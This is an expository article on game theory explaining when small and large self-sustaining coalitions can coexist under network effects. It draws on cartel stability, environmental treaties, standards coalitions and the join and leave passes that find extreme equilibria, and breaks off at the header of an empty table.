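# Small and Large Self-Sustaining Coalitions in Cooperation Games with Network Effects

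## Background: coalitions, network effects and equilibrium

In the simplest coalition games that economists study, a coalition is the set of players who have chosen to join something, such as a technical standard, a treaty, a cartel or a telephone network. Membership is often worth more to each member when there are more members, which economists call a network effect. When this effect is strong, the same players, with the same costs and tastes, can end up in either a small lasting coalition or a large one.

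Bar codes show how the same firms, with the same equipment, can remain at either low or high adoption. A manufacturer that prints codes on its packages gains mainly when shops own scanners, and a shop gains from a scanner mainly when the packages on its shelves carry codes. Suppose a handful of firms adopt the code because it helps them track their own stock, whatever anyone else does. The other firms stay out because too few of their partners use the code for the equipment to pay for itself. No firm is making a mistake. Now suppose nearly every firm has adopted. A firm that dropped the code would save a little money but lose the use of everyone else's labels and scanners, so it keeps the code.

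Basker and Simcoe (2020), in *Upstream, Downstream*, found evidence of network effects in the spread of the Universal Product Code between 1975 and 1992. This makes the two pictures plausible, but it does not prove that the market could have stayed in the first one, since a network effect may be too weak to keep anyone from adopting the code.

### The joining game

The game has *n* players, who independently choose whether to join a single coalition that is open to all of them. Real decisions are seldom this simple at the start. Countries negotiating a treaty argue over many clauses, but *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) points out that once the text exists, each country usually chooses only whether to ratify it.

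Each player's payoff depends on his or her own choice and on who else has joined. Let *S* be the set of other players who have joined. Player *i*'s joining gain is then

g_i(S) = (payoff to *i* from joining *S*) − (payoff to *i* from staying outside *S*).

A network effect raises the first term as *S* grows. The second term can rise too, because some coalitions have spillovers that benefit outsiders. For example, a cartel that pushes up the price of a good also enriches rivals outside it. A growing coalition can therefore become better for its members while joining it becomes less attractive. Complementarity, the property that the joining gain rises with membership, must be checked separately in each game.

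The payoffs may summarise much of what happens later. In *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012), countries first decide whether to sign a pollution treaty. The signatories then choose their pollution cuts to maximise their joint welfare, and each country foresees the result when it decides whether to sign.

### Equilibrium and stability

A Nash equilibrium is a list of choices, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing his or her own choice while the others keep theirs. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, developed the idea for players who act without collaborating or communicating. In the joining game it comes down to two checks on a coalition. Every member must have a joining gain of at least zero, measured against the other members. Every outsider must have a joining gain of zero or less. A coalition that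 passes both is self-sustaining. (Players could also leave the decision to chance; a self-sustaining coalition is an equilibrium in which nobody does, which game theorists call a pure one.)

Economists who study cartels arrived at the same checks from another side. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) took an industry of *n* identical firms in which *k* firms form a cartel and set the price, while the rest sell as much as they like at that price. Write π_d(k) for the profit of a cartel member and π_c(k) for the profit of an outsider. The cartel is internally stable if

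π_c(k − 1) ≤ π_d(k),

so that a member who left would earn no more outside the shrunken cartel than it earns now. It is externally stable if

π_d(k + 1) ≤ π_c(k),

so that an outsider who joined would earn no more inside the enlarged cartel. An empty cartel has no members to lose and counts as internally stable; a cartel of the whole industry has nobody left to attract and counts as externally stable.

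Rearranged, the first inequality requires the *k*-th member's gain from joining to be at least zero, and the second requires the next firm's gain from joining to be zero or less. Together, these are the conditions for a Nash equilibrium of the joining game. Thoron's *Formation of a Coalition-Proof Stable Cartel* (1998) proves this equivalence formally. When firms are identical, one stable size corresponds to many equilibria that differ only in their members. For example, ten firms can form a cartel of three in 120 ways. To break ties, Karp and Simon assume that an indifferent country joins, so they require the next joiner's gain to be strictly negative. This matters only when a gain is exactly zero.

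An example from the cartel paper illustrates the conditions. Demand at price *p* is n(1 − p), and producing a quantity *q* costs each firm q²/2. Three is the only stable cartel size whenever the industry has at least four firms. With ten firms, a member of the three-firm cartel earns about 0.1279. If it left, the two remaining members would set a lower price and it would earn 0.1275, so it stays. An outsider earns 0.1308, more than any member, but would earn 0.1302 if it joined, so it stays out.

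This industry has a small self-sustaining coalition but no large one. When the cartel has more than three members, a firm earns more by selling freely at the cartel's price than by belonging to the cartel, and the difference increases as the cartel grows. A second, larger self-sustaining coalition could exist only if the gain from joining became positive again at a higher membership.

The match between stability and Nash equilibrium depends on open membership. If members could turn applicants away, a coalition might last even though outsiders wanted to join. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, describe entry both with and without the consent of existing members. Any firm involved can veto a joint technical standard, but one firm can build an adapter alone. In the 1960s, Honeywell did not need IBM's consent to develop a program that let its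 mainframes run software written for IBM machines.

Both checks also consider only one player's move at a time. A small coalition can therefore be stable even if six outsiders would all gain by joining at the same time, as long as none of them would gain by joining alone.

### Coordination and free riding

Economists call one outcome Pareto-better than another if at least one player prefers it and no player is worse off. Suppose one self-sustaining coalition contains another, in a game where growth in membership never hurts anybody. Then no player is worse off under the larger coalition. Players who belong to both have more fellow members, and players who belong to neither receive at least as much spillover. If a player who belongs only to the larger coalition left it, the remaining members would still include everyone in the smaller one, so that player would do at least as well as outside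 the smaller coalition. Because the larger coalition is self-sustaining, leaving would not make that player better off, so staying is at least as good.

Where membership does harm others, the ranking can reverse. In Schelling's example, a person may want to carry a visible weapon if and only if everyone else does. The coalition of people who carry weapons is then self-sustaining when it includes everyone, but everyone may prefer the empty coalition, in which no one is armed.

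Even when all players would be better off if everyone joined, two different obstacles can prevent this. One is a coordination problem, in which each player wants to join if enough others do. In the table below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| Coordination problem | B joins | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins** | 2, 2 | −1, 0 |
| **A stays out** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

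Two players, A and B, each choose whether to join a coalition. Joining changes a player's payoff by −1 if the other stays out and by +2 if the other joins. It is an equilibrium for both to stay out, and also for both to join.

In a free-rider problem, each player prefers to stay out whatever the others do. Suppose joining costs a player 3 and gives each of the two players a benefit of 2, whether or not they join.

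| Free-rider problem | B joins | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A stays out** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

The joining gain is now −1 whether or not the other player joins, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. The only equilibrium is for both players to stay out and get nothing, although each would get 1 if both joined.

Schelling distinguished improvements that enforce themselves once people expect them from those that need coercion, an enforceable contract or a way to make each person's choice conditional on the others'. Talking may be enough for A and B in the first table, but it would not help in the second, because each would still gain by letting the other join alone.

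One game can contain both a coordination problem and a free-rider problem. Suppose there are eleven players, and each gets a payoff of *x* for staying out and 2x − 6 for joining, where *x* is the number of other players who join. If five join, each of them gets 2, which is more than the zero that everyone would get if nobody joined. Schelling calls such a coalition viable. It is not self-sustaining, because each of the five could get 4 by leaving. If all eleven join, each gets 14 and would get only 10 by leaving, so the full coalition is self-sustaining. With the same payoff formulas but only six players, each gets 4 if all join and could get 5 by leaving, so the coordination problem becomes a pure free-rider problem. Schelling therefore described the many-person prisoner's dilemma as a "truncated dual equilibrium", in which the population is too small to reach the point where joining is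 better than staying out.

How many countries will sign a treaty depends heavily on the problem it faces. Karp and Simon prove that an environmental agreement among identical countries never has more than three members in equilibrium if its benefits grow in proportion to total pollution cuts and each country's marginal cost of cutting rises at a steady or increasing rate. They also cite earlier work in which a clean technology becomes more worthwhile as more countries adopt it. In that case, the treaty becomes a coordination game, and full participation can be an equilibrium.

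### Where the idea came from

Schelling, an economist at Harvard, studied when people who face an either-or choice, and care how many others choose the same way, end up in a state they would all like to leave. His first example was ice hockey. After the Boston player Teddy Green suffered a brain injury from a stick, *Newsweek* quoted another player who thought it foolish not to wear a helmet but didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". The player added that nobody would mind if the league required helmets. Schelling plotted the payoff to each choice against the number of people making it, and sorted the possible pairs of curves by where they cross and which outcome people prefer. For most of the paper he assumed that people are identical, which makes the curves easy to read but leaves out the differences in cost and influence that often determine who joins first.

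Jeffrey Rohlfs, at Bell Laboratories, faced the commercial problem of how to launch a new communications service, such as video calling, that is worthless to its first subscriber. Earlier economists had asked how to price telephone service when each new subscriber benefits the others. Rohlfs generally took the price as given and asked how network effects change demand, as Schmalensee (2011) explains in *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook*, his introduction to a reprint of Rohlfs's paper. Rohlfs's central concept, the equilibrium user set, is the same as a self-sustaining coalition. It is a set of subscribers who all want to stay while everyone else wants to remain outside.

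Schmalensee gives an example with four people. The first two want to talk only to each other, and so do the last two. If the price is low enough, four sets of users can last: nobody, the first pair, the second pair, and all four.

For a large population Rohlfs worked out a case in which subscribers care only about how many others subscribe. Each person would pay some maximum amount if everyone else were connected, and these amounts are spread evenly between 0 and 100. When a fraction *f* of the population subscribes, the service is worth *f* times that maximum. The subscribers are the keenest people, so the least keen of them has a maximum of 100(1 − f), and in equilibrium that person is just willing to pay the price *p*:

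100 f(1 − f) = p.

At a price of 16, the equation holds at *f* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.8, and zero subscription is also an equilibrium. The equilibrium at 0.2 is unstable. With slightly fewer than 20% subscribed, people leave until no subscribers remain, and with slightly more, the service grows to 80%. Rohlfs called the 20% tipping level the critical mass. Above a price of 25, the equation has no solution, and zero subscription is the only equilibrium.

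Katz and Shapiro turned from a single service to competition between firms. They asked how network effects shape such a market, and whether firms have the right incentives to make their products compatible. In their model, consumers form expectations about the size of each network before they buy, and in equilibrium those expectations are correct. When products are incompatible, there may be several equilibria, because consumers who expect a seller to dominate will pay more for its product, and it then does dominate. When all products are compatible, the network effect remains but there is only one equilibrium. Demand cannot get stuck at a low level, because some consumers would buy even with no other users, and each further user adds less value than the one before. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks tend to resist compatibility even when it would raise total welfare, while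 firms with small networks tend to favour it.

Expectations matter much more in their account than in Rohlfs's. Schmalensee attributes the difference to durability. A subscriber who can cancel at little cost only has to consider who is connected now, while the buyer of an expensive machine has to guess who will own one in later years.

Any joining game therefore raises two questions, which coalitions can last and which one forms when more than one can. The checks on members and outsiders answer the first. For the second, Rohlfs could use the payoffs and the initial set of subscribers to narrow the possible outcomes. He concluded that, within those limits, the outcome depends entirely on how people adjust, and it may matter whether the outsiders who want to join do so before the dissatisfied members leave.

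## Checking whether joining becomes more attractive as membership grows

Complementarity is a condition on the joining gain g_i(S), and it must hold at every level of membership:

g_i(S ∪ {j}) ≥ g_i(S)

for every player *i*, every set *S* of other members and every further player *j* who might join them. Economists call this property increasing differences, because the joining gain is itself a difference between two payoffs. Write u_i(in, S) for player *i*'s payoff as a member and u_i(out, S) for the payoff as an outsider. The condition then becomes

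u_i(in, S ∪ {j}) − u_i(in, S) ≥ u_i(out, S ∪ {j}) − u_i(out, S).

The left side is what *i* gains from *j* joining if *i* is a member, and the right side is what *i* gains if *i* is an outsider. Neither has to be positive. In Schelling's example of visible weapons, another armed person may make everybody worse off, but the gain from carrying a weapon still rises if unarmed people are harmed more than armed people.

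When players are identical, the gain g(*k*) from joining depends only on the number *k* of other members, so the test is to compute g(0), g(1) and so on up to g(n − 1) and check that no value is lower than the one before it. The ten-firm cartel of d'Aspremont and colleagues fails this test because a firm gains by joining two others but loses by joining three. When players differ, each one needs a separate check, because the gain can rise on average while falling for some players.

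### Why benefits to others are not enough

Suppose that each country that switches to clean energy gives every country, including itself, a benefit *b*. Clean energy costs *c* and fossil energy costs *d*. If *k* other countries switch, a country gets b(k + 1) − c by switching and bk − d by not switching, so the joining gain is b + d − c. However large *b* is, this gain is the same for every *k*, because a country benefits from the others' switching whether or not it switches too.

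Heijmans (2022), in *The Global Climate Game*, changes one thing. The cost of clean energy, c(n), falls with the number *n* of countries that use it, so the joining gain becomes

g(k) = b + d − c(k + 1),

which rises with *k*. Take five countries with b = 4, d = 1 and a cost that falls from 10 for a lone user to 8, 6, 4 and finally 2. As the number of others who switch goes from zero to four, the gain runs −5, −3, −1, 1, 3. Nobody wants to switch alone, and nobody wants to be the only one who has not. In general, universal switching is an equilibrium when b ≥ c(N) − d, where *N* is the number of countries, and universal refusal is one when b ≤ c(1) − d. In the example, both hold for any *b* from 1 to 9. (Heijmans goes on to study which equilibrium countries play when they are unsure of *b*, and how a subsidy could secure the better one.)

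A gain that rises with membership must also become positive before any country will switch. With *b* at 0.5, the gain in the example climbs from −8.5 to −0.5, so no country ever switches, although each would get 0.5 if all switched and gets −1 if none does. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1997) bases its theory on games of this kind. Each additional cooperator helps other cooperators at least as much as it helps defectors, so the gain is flat or rising. But Barrett sets the cost high enough to keep the gain negative even when everyone else cooperates, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma with or without complementarity.

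If players are identical and the gain from joining strictly increases with the number of other members, only the empty and full coalitions can be self-sustaining. When the members of a partial coalition are willing to stay, any outsider strictly prefers to join, because an outsider who joins would have one more fellow member than each current member has now. A small non-empty coalition and a large one can therefore both be self-sustaining in the same game only if players differ or the gain falls over some range.

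### Where complementarity comes from

Compatibility is the most familiar reason that joining becomes more attractive as membership grows. Users of a technical standard, for example, can exchange files, parts or calls. If each member is worth *v* to every other member and nothing to outsiders, each new member raises the gain from joining by *v*. If outsiders can buy an adapter that gives them half the benefit, each new member raises the gain by only *v*/2. Growth can also make joining more attractive through a second market, as when more electric cars attract more charging stations, which make electric cars more useful.

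Members may also share a fixed cost. Suppose a facility costs 12 and is worth 15 to each member, and outsiders cannot use it. A lone member pays 12, two pay 6 each and three pay 4 each, so the joining gain rises from 3 to 9 to 11. This rise depends on excluding outsiders. If they can use the facility for free once anyone has paid for it, the gain is still 3 for the first member but −6 for the second, so the coalition stops at one member. For later members, the gain rises towards zero but never reaches it. Heijmans also mentions costs that fall because users learn by doing or pass on technical knowledge. There too, it matters whether an outsider can pick up the knowledge without joining.

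Business lost to outsiders is a less reliable source of complementarity. A firm that adopts a costly rule, such as a higher labour standard, may lose customers to firms that have not adopted it. As more firms adopt the rule, customers have fewer firms to switch to. Suppose there are six firms, and each outsider has room for one unit of displaced business. A lone member loses five units. If one other firm has already joined, a firm that joins loses two units of existing business and gives up the one unit it would have captured as an outsider, for a total loss of three. The last firm to join loses only one unit. Complementarity holds in this example because the loss from joining falls steadily as membership grows.

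The result depends on the limit on how much business outsiders can take. If each outsider could instead take one unit from every member, the sacrifice would be five units at every level of membership, because as others joined, a member's losses would shrink and the business available to a remaining outsider would grow by the same amount.

Penalties on outsiders work on the other half of the joining gain, by making it worse to stay out. Suppose members refuse to trade with outsiders, and trade between any two countries is worth *w* to each of them. A member loses *w* for every outsider, and an outsider loses *w* for every member. With *k* of the n − 1 other countries in the coalition, the ban adds

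wk − w(n − 1 − k) = w(2k − n + 1)

to the joining gain. It discourages joining while fewer than half of the others are members and encourages it once more than half are. A trade ban therefore makes a large coalition easier to keep and harder to start.

Barrett points out that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries outside it, whereas the Kyoto Protocol on climate change has nothing to deter free riders. Penalties also have to be credible. In Barrett's theory, the countries meant to punish a defector may all prefer to renegotiate, and this becomes more likely as their number grows, because the punishment then harms more of them.

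### Why free riding keeps treaties small

Standard models of environmental treaties have none of these features, and in them a treaty helps outsiders more as it grows. Barrett (1994) found in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that treaties without an outside enforcer can do little to improve on uncoordinated behaviour when many countries share the resource.

A simple version shows why. Each unit of pollution a country cuts is worth 1 to every country, and cutting *q* units costs q²/2. A country acting alone cuts one unit, because any further cut would cost it more than it gains. A coalition of *n* countries counts the benefit to all *n*, so each member cuts *n* units.

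Karp and Simon split the effect of joining into two steps. When a country becomes the *n*-th member, it first raises its own cut from 1 to n − 1, the level of the existing members. This leaves it worse off by (n − 2)²/2. Then all *n* members cut one unit more, which leaves the newcomer better off by 1/2. The reward for joining is always the same, while the sacrifice grows with the square of membership. In terms of the number of other members,

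g(k) = 1/2 − (k − 1)²/2.

The gain from joining is 0.5 with one other member, 0 with two and −1.5 with three, so the treaty stops growing at three countries. By Karp and Simon's formula, those three achieve about 12% of the possible gains from cooperation if there are ten countries, and about 0.1% if there are a hundred.

Some models produce large treaties, but mostly where there is little to gain from them. Finus, Furini and Rohrer, in *The Efficacy of International Environmental Agreements when Adaptation Matters*, use Barrett's name for this pattern, the "paradox of cooperation". Karp and Simon take an example from a later book of Barrett's. Each country can cut at most one unit of pollution, at a cost *c* greater than its own benefit of 1. A coalition acts only if it has at least *c* members. With a hundred countries and a cost of 2.5, three countries sign, and they secure 292.5 of a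 possible gain of 9,750. With a cost of 95.5, 96 countries sign and secure 432 of a possible 450. The 96 stay in because if one left, cutting would no longer be worth its cost to the other 95, and they would stop.

Finus and colleagues checked whether the paradox survives when countries can also adapt to climate change, for example by building sea walls. Without adaptation, outsiders respond to a treaty by cutting pollution less, which offsets part of the treaty's effect. With adaptation, a country spends less on sea walls when others cut more, and further cuts in pollution may then become more valuable to it. If this effect is strong enough, outsiders cut more when members do, and even a treaty of all countries can be stable. The paradox still persisted except when adaptation and pollution cuts reinforce each other, an assumption for which Finus and colleagues see no empirical support.

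### When a large treaty is possible

Karp and Simon's limit of three members depends on marginal costs rising at a steady or increasing rate, which earlier models assumed without much discussion. If marginal cost flattens out somewhere, a treaty of any size can be stable.

Suppose that marginal cost in the example above rises as before up to a cut of five units, then rises twenty times more slowly. Five members still cut five units each, but if a sixth joins, it becomes worthwhile for each of the six to cut 25 units.

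| Other members | Joining gain, original costs | Joining gain, flatter costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 4 | −4 | −4 |
| 5 | −7.5 | 2 |
| 6 | −12 | −88 |

Treaties of three and of six are now both stable. A fourth country would lose by joining the small treaty, while a sixth prompts the others to respond so strongly that it gains more than it sacrifices. The game still fails the test for complementarity. Beyond three members, only the sixth gains by joining, and the gain from joining drops sharply after that, so the larger treaty is stable only because each member is pivotal. In Heijmans's game, by contrast, a member of the full coalition would want to stay even if one other country left.

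A cost curve with this shape can arise when a country has several technologies to choose from. In another of Karp and Simon's examples, countries can replace coal with gas, which cuts emissions modestly at low cost, or with solar power, which removes all emissions at a higher cost. If gas cuts half a unit for 0.9 and solar cuts a full unit for 3.45, a treaty of two countries uses gas and is stable. At six members the treaty switches to solar, and the sixth country gains 0.05 by joining, so a treaty of six is also stable. If solar cost 3.6, six members would still switch, but the sixth would lose 0.1 by joining, so the larger treaty would not be stable.

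Karp and Simon also calculated how much the cost of cutting pollution must fall to support a given treaty. If benefits grow in proportion to total cuts, the smallest sufficient reduction, measured as the area between the old and new cost curves, equals the loss that the last member would otherwise suffer. In the original example, this is 7.5 for a treaty of six and 31.5 for a treaty of ten. It also matters where the savings fall, because cheaper cuts at the level that a treaty one country smaller would choose make it more tempting to stay out. Karp and Simon do not treat their result as grounds for optimism about real agreements, since suitable cost functions might be hard to bring about.

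In Battaglini and Harstad's model in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, the length of a treaty depends on the size of the coalition. Countries that invest in green technology weaken their position at the next negotiation, which discourages them from investing. Only large coalitions commit to long agreements that avoid this problem, so a country may join to help secure one.

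### Competition inside a standards coalition

Firms that share a technical standard gain from a larger network, but their products also become closer substitutes. Economides and Skrzypacz (2003), in *Standards Coalitions Formation and Market Structure in Network Industries*, put both effects into one profit formula. A firm's profit rises with the share *s* of all firms that use its standard, and falls with a concentration index *H*, the sum of the squared shares of all the standards:

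profit = β + αs − (1 − α)H,

where β is a constant and α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the network effect relative to competition.

Several standards can coexist in this model, and membership is closed. One firm proposes a coalition and a division of the profits. The coalition forms only if every invited firm accepts. The remaining firms then go through the same procedure. With thirteen firms, Economides and Skrzypacz found the following outcomes.

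| Strength of network effect (α) | Number of firms on each standard |
|---|---|
| below 0.133 | every firm alone |
| 0.133 to 0.235 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 |
| 0.235 to 0.278 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 1 |
| 0.278 to 0.316 | 5, 4, 3, 1 |
| 0.316 to 0.381 | 6, 5, 2 |
| 0.381 to 0.435 | 7, 5, 1 |
| 0.435 to 0.480 | 9, 4 |
| 0.480 to 0.552 | 10, 3 |
| 0.552 to 0.606 | 11, 2 |
| 0.606 to 0.649 | 12, 1 |
| above 0.649 | 13 |

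The firms never split into equal groups unless each firm stands alone. A single standard requires a stronger network effect in larger industries, but the required α never exceeds two thirds.

It would be natural to conclude that competition makes outsiders reluctant to join a big coalition. The profit formula implies the opposite. If a lone firm joins a coalition of *m* firms in an industry of *N*, its profit changes by

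(m/N) × [α − 2(1 − α)/N].

This rises with *m* whenever α exceeds 2/(N + 2), which is 0.133 for thirteen firms. Above that level, lone firms always want to join, and their incentive grows with the coalition's size.

Existing members stop the coalition from growing. Each newcomer adds the same amount to the value of their network, but increases concentration more when the coalition is already large. At an α of 0.62, a thirteenth firm would gain about 0.52 by joining the other twelve, and each of the twelve would lose about 0.006. The newcomer could easily compensate them, but it cannot credibly offer to accept less than the others, because patient firms within a coalition end up with nearly equal shares in this bargaining game. If membership were open, all thirteen firms would adopt a single standard under the same payoffs.

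### A gain that rises and then falls

Competition can also limit an open coalition if its cost falls on members and a firm can avoid it by staying out. Suppose each other member brings a joining firm 6 in network benefits, joining costs 6, and crowding among the members costs the firm k². The joining gain is then

g(k) = 6k − k² − 6,

and for zero to six other members it runs −6, −1, 2, 3, 2, −1, −6. In an industry of twelve firms, two sizes are self-sustaining. Nobody joins an empty coalition. In a coalition of five, each member sees four others and gains 2 by staying, while an outsider sees five and would lose 1 by joining. A coalition of three or four attracts new members, and one of two loses those it has.

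The point where the gain turns positive is therefore a tipping point, and membership settles where the gain turns negative again. If the industry had only five firms, the gain would never turn negative again and all five would belong to the larger coalition. If joining were free, even a coalition of one would attract another firm, and firms would no longer be stuck at the empty coalition.

### Testing a recent model: banks that share warnings

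Applied papers sometimes infer complementarity from network effects alone. In *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026) study a model in which banks can cooperate to detect money laundering. Members build a shared detection system by exchanging the parameters of their own models rather than their customers' records. Ni and colleagues state that the decision to take part has increasing differences, but their assumptions do not guarantee it.

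A bank's joining gain in the model is the improvement in its detection, minus the cost of additional investigations, minus the cost of revealing information to competitors, plus a credit for accurate warnings. Ni and colleagues assume that each new member improves detection for the others, though by less each time. This is compatible with complementarity, which requires only that the joining gain keep rising as membership grows. Complementarity is also easier to satisfy because a bank outside the federation relies on its own data and gets the same payoff however many others join. But the costs and the credit also depend on membership, and the paper doesn't restrict how they change. If a new member improves a bank's detection by 3 but raises its investigation costs by 4, and nothing else changes, joining becomes less attractive. The fixed outside payoff is also questionable, since Ni and colleagues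 say elsewhere that better detection benefits all institutions by reducing risk in the financial system.

A second argument is based on payments between two banks. The chance of detecting an illicit payment is highest if both banks are members, lower if only one is, and lowest if neither is. This ranking doesn't establish complementarity, which also requires that the second bank to join raise the chance of detection by at least as much as the first. Suppose the chances are 80%, 60% and 20%. The first bank then adds 40 percentage points and the second only 20, so the banks are substitutes. They would be complements if the middle figure were 30%, because the first bank would add 10 points and the second 50.

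Competition for depositors, however, tends to make joining less attractive as membership grows. In a later part of the paper, customers dislike strict monitoring, and banks that monitor more lose market share to those that monitor less. Suppose ten otherwise equal banks pay the same interest, and strict monitoring halves a bank's weight in the paper's market-share formula. The first bank to adopt it drops from 10% of the market to 5.3%. If the other nine have already adopted it, the last bank holds 18.2% and would fall to 10% by adopting it too. The loss is 4.7 percentage points for the first bank and 8.2 for the last, so if membership required strict monitoring, the last bank outside would lose the most business by joining.

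## Finding every coalition that sustains itself

Ten players can form 1,024 different coalitions and thirty can form more than a billion, so checking every coalition soon becomes impractical. Biggar and Shames (2025), in *Preference graphs*, draw a game as a network of arrows. Each point is one complete set of choices, which in the joining game means one coalition. Each arrow leads to the coalition that results when a single player switches to the choice they prefer. A coalition is self-sustaining if no arrow leads away from it.

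Some games have no such point. If A wants to belong only when B does, and B wants to belong only when A does not, the arrows form a cycle. Complementarity rules this out, and also makes it possible to find the smallest and largest self-sustaining coalitions in a few steps, without drawing the network.

### Identical players: everyone or no one

When players are identical and the gain from joining rises strictly with membership, as in the clean-energy game, only an empty or a full coalition can sustain itself. A partial coalition of *m* players would need both g(m − 1) ≥ 0 and g(m) ≤ 0, which is impossible if g is strictly increasing.

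The empty coalition sustains itself if g(0) ≤ 0, and the full one does if g(n − 1) ≥ 0. At least one of these conditions always holds, because a gain that is positive for a lone member is still positive when everyone else has joined. In their survey *Strategic complementarity in games*, Vives and Vravosinos (2024) state more generally that when identical players each choose a point on a single scale and complementarity is strict, they all make the same choice in every equilibrium.

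The word "strictly" rules out the case where the gain is exactly zero at several levels of membership. A partial coalition could last at those levels, but only because nobody would care whether they belonged.

When players differ, a small, non-empty coalition and a large one can both be self-sustaining. Even players with the same costs can differ in whom they respond to. Neary (2026), in *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games*, gives an example with six players who each want to join when more than 60% of their neighbours have joined. Five of them form a chain, A–B–C–D–E, and F is linked only to C. There are four self-sustaining coalitions: nobody, {A, B, C, F}, {C, D, E, F} and everybody. When A, B, C and F are in, C stays because two of its three neighbours are in. D stays out because only one of its two neighbours is in, and E stays out because D does. The proof for identical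 players fails here because C and D have the same threshold but see different shares of their neighbours in the coalition.

### Working up from nobody and down from everybody

The procedure for finding the smallest and largest self-sustaining coalitions has two passes. The join pass starts with an empty coalition. Outsiders who would strictly gain by joining do so one at a time, and nobody may leave. The leave pass starts with everybody in the coalition. Members who would strictly gain by leaving do so one at a time, and nobody may join. Each pass stops when no player wants to make the permitted move. A player can move only once per pass, so each pass takes at most *n* moves.

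The join pass always stops at a self-sustaining coalition. No outsider wants to join, because otherwise the pass would continue. Members don't want to leave either, because each gained by joining, and under complementarity later arrivals cannot have reduced that gain.

Every other self-sustaining coalition contains this one. To see why, let *E* be any self-sustaining coalition, and suppose that the join pass brings in someone who does not belong to *E*. Let *i* be the first such player and *T* the coalition that *i* joined. Everyone in *T* belongs to *E*, so complementarity gives

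0 < g_i(T) ≤ g_i(E).

Player *i* would then also gain by joining *E*, which contradicts the assumption that *E* is self-sustaining. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the leave pass. The first member of *E* to leave does so from a coalition at least as large as *E*, and would therefore want to leave *E* too. So every self-sustaining coalition contains the result of the join pass and lies within the result of the leave pass. The order of moves doesn't matter, because a game can have only one smallest and one largest equilibrium.

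Topkis proved in 1979 that games of this kind have a smallest and a largest equilibrium, and he gave an algorithm for finding them, as Milgrom and Roberts (1990) report in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*. Vives and Vravosinos credit Vives with showing that any two equilibria have a smallest equilibrium above both and a largest one below both.

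The procedure depends on complementarity. In the earlier example of twelve firms with crowding costs, the gain from joining rose and then fell. If all twelve start inside and leave one at a time, they stop when five remain, but which five remain depends on who leaves first. All 792 possible five-firm coalitions are self-sustaining, and none contains another.

Milgrom and Roberts proved that the same limits apply even if players do not start with correct expectations about each other. Players can rule out any choice that is worse than the alternative whatever the others do, then any choice that is worse given the choices that remain, and so on until they can rule out nothing more. Every remaining combination of choices lies between the results of the two passes. If both passes stop at the same coalition, it is the only equilibrium, and players who know each other's payoffs can reason their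 way to it.

The limits may be too wide to be useful. If the players are identical and would all stay out of an empty coalition but all stay in a full one, the limits do not rule out any coalition.

### The ten-player example

In this example, a player who stays out gets a payoff of zero, and a player who joins gets the number of other members minus their own cost. The cost is −0.5 for player 1, 0.5 for player 2, 1.5 for player 3, *c* for each of players 4 to 9, and 12 for player 10. Player 1 gains by joining even alone, while player 10 would lose even if all nine others joined.

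Suppose that *c* is between 3 and 8. In the join pass, player 1 joins an empty coalition and gains 0.5. Players 2 and 3 then join in turn, and each also gains 0.5. The coalition now has three members, which is less than *c*, so players 4 to 9 stay out, as does player 10. The pass stops at {1, 2, 3}.

In the leave pass, player 10 sees nine others, would lose 3 by staying, and leaves. Each of players 4 to 9 then sees eight others, which is more than *c*, and stays. Players 1, 2 and 3 have lower costs, so they also stay. The pass stops at {1, …, 9}.

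No other coalition is self-sustaining. By the argument above, any other candidate must contain players 1, 2 and 3 and leave out player 10, so it must include some but not all of players 4 to 9. Let *m* be the number it includes, from one to five. Each of these *m* players has *m* + 2 fellow members, namely players 1 to 3 and the other *m* − 1, and stays only if *c* ≤ *m* + 2. Each of players 4 to 9 outside the coalition sees *m* + 3 members and stays out only if *c* ≥ *m* + 3. No value of *c* satisfies both conditions. This is the proof for identical players, applied to the six who have the same cost.

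| Cost *c* of players 4 to 9 | Smallest self-sustaining coalition | Largest self-sustaining coalition |
|---|---|---|
| below 3 | {1, …, 9} | {1, …, 9} |
| between 3 and 8 | {1, 2, 3} | {1, …, 9} |
| above 8 | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |

The small coalition disappears when *c* falls below 3, because three members are then enough to attract the next player. The large one disappears when *c* rises above 8, because eight fellow members are then too few to keep players 4 to 9. Both coalitions survive when *c* is exactly 3 or 8, but players 4 to 9 are indifferent about joining the small one at 3 and about leaving the large one at 8.

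Milgrom and Roberts proved a general version of this pattern. A change that makes joining more attractive either enlarges the smallest and largest equilibria or leaves them unchanged, but the growth need not be gradual. As *c* falls from 10 to 0, the largest equilibrium jumps from three members to nine at *c* = 8, and the smallest makes the same jump at *c* = 3. Between those values, lowering *c* changes neither coalition.

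### Equilibria in the middle

A game can have more equilibria than the two that the two passes find, and overlooking this is a common error. Suppose that *c* is 5.5 in the example, and we then change the cost to 4.5 for players 4 to 6 and to 6.5 for players 7 to 9. The average is still 5.5, and the two passes still stop at {1, 2, 3} and {1, …, 9}. But {1, …, 6} is now self-sustaining too, because players 4 to 6 each see five others, which is enough, while players 7 to 9 see six members and need seven.

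When only the number of other members matters, a simple count finds every equilibrium. Leaving ties aside, let N(k) be the number of players who would want to belong if they saw *k* other members. A coalition of *m* players is self-sustaining if its members are all willing to belong when they see m − 1 others and nobody else is willing to join on seeing *m*. A coalition of that size therefore exists exactly when

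N(m − 1) = N(m) = m.

(For an empty coalition, the condition is simply N(0) = 0. For a full one it is N(n − 1) = n.)

| Other members, *k* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
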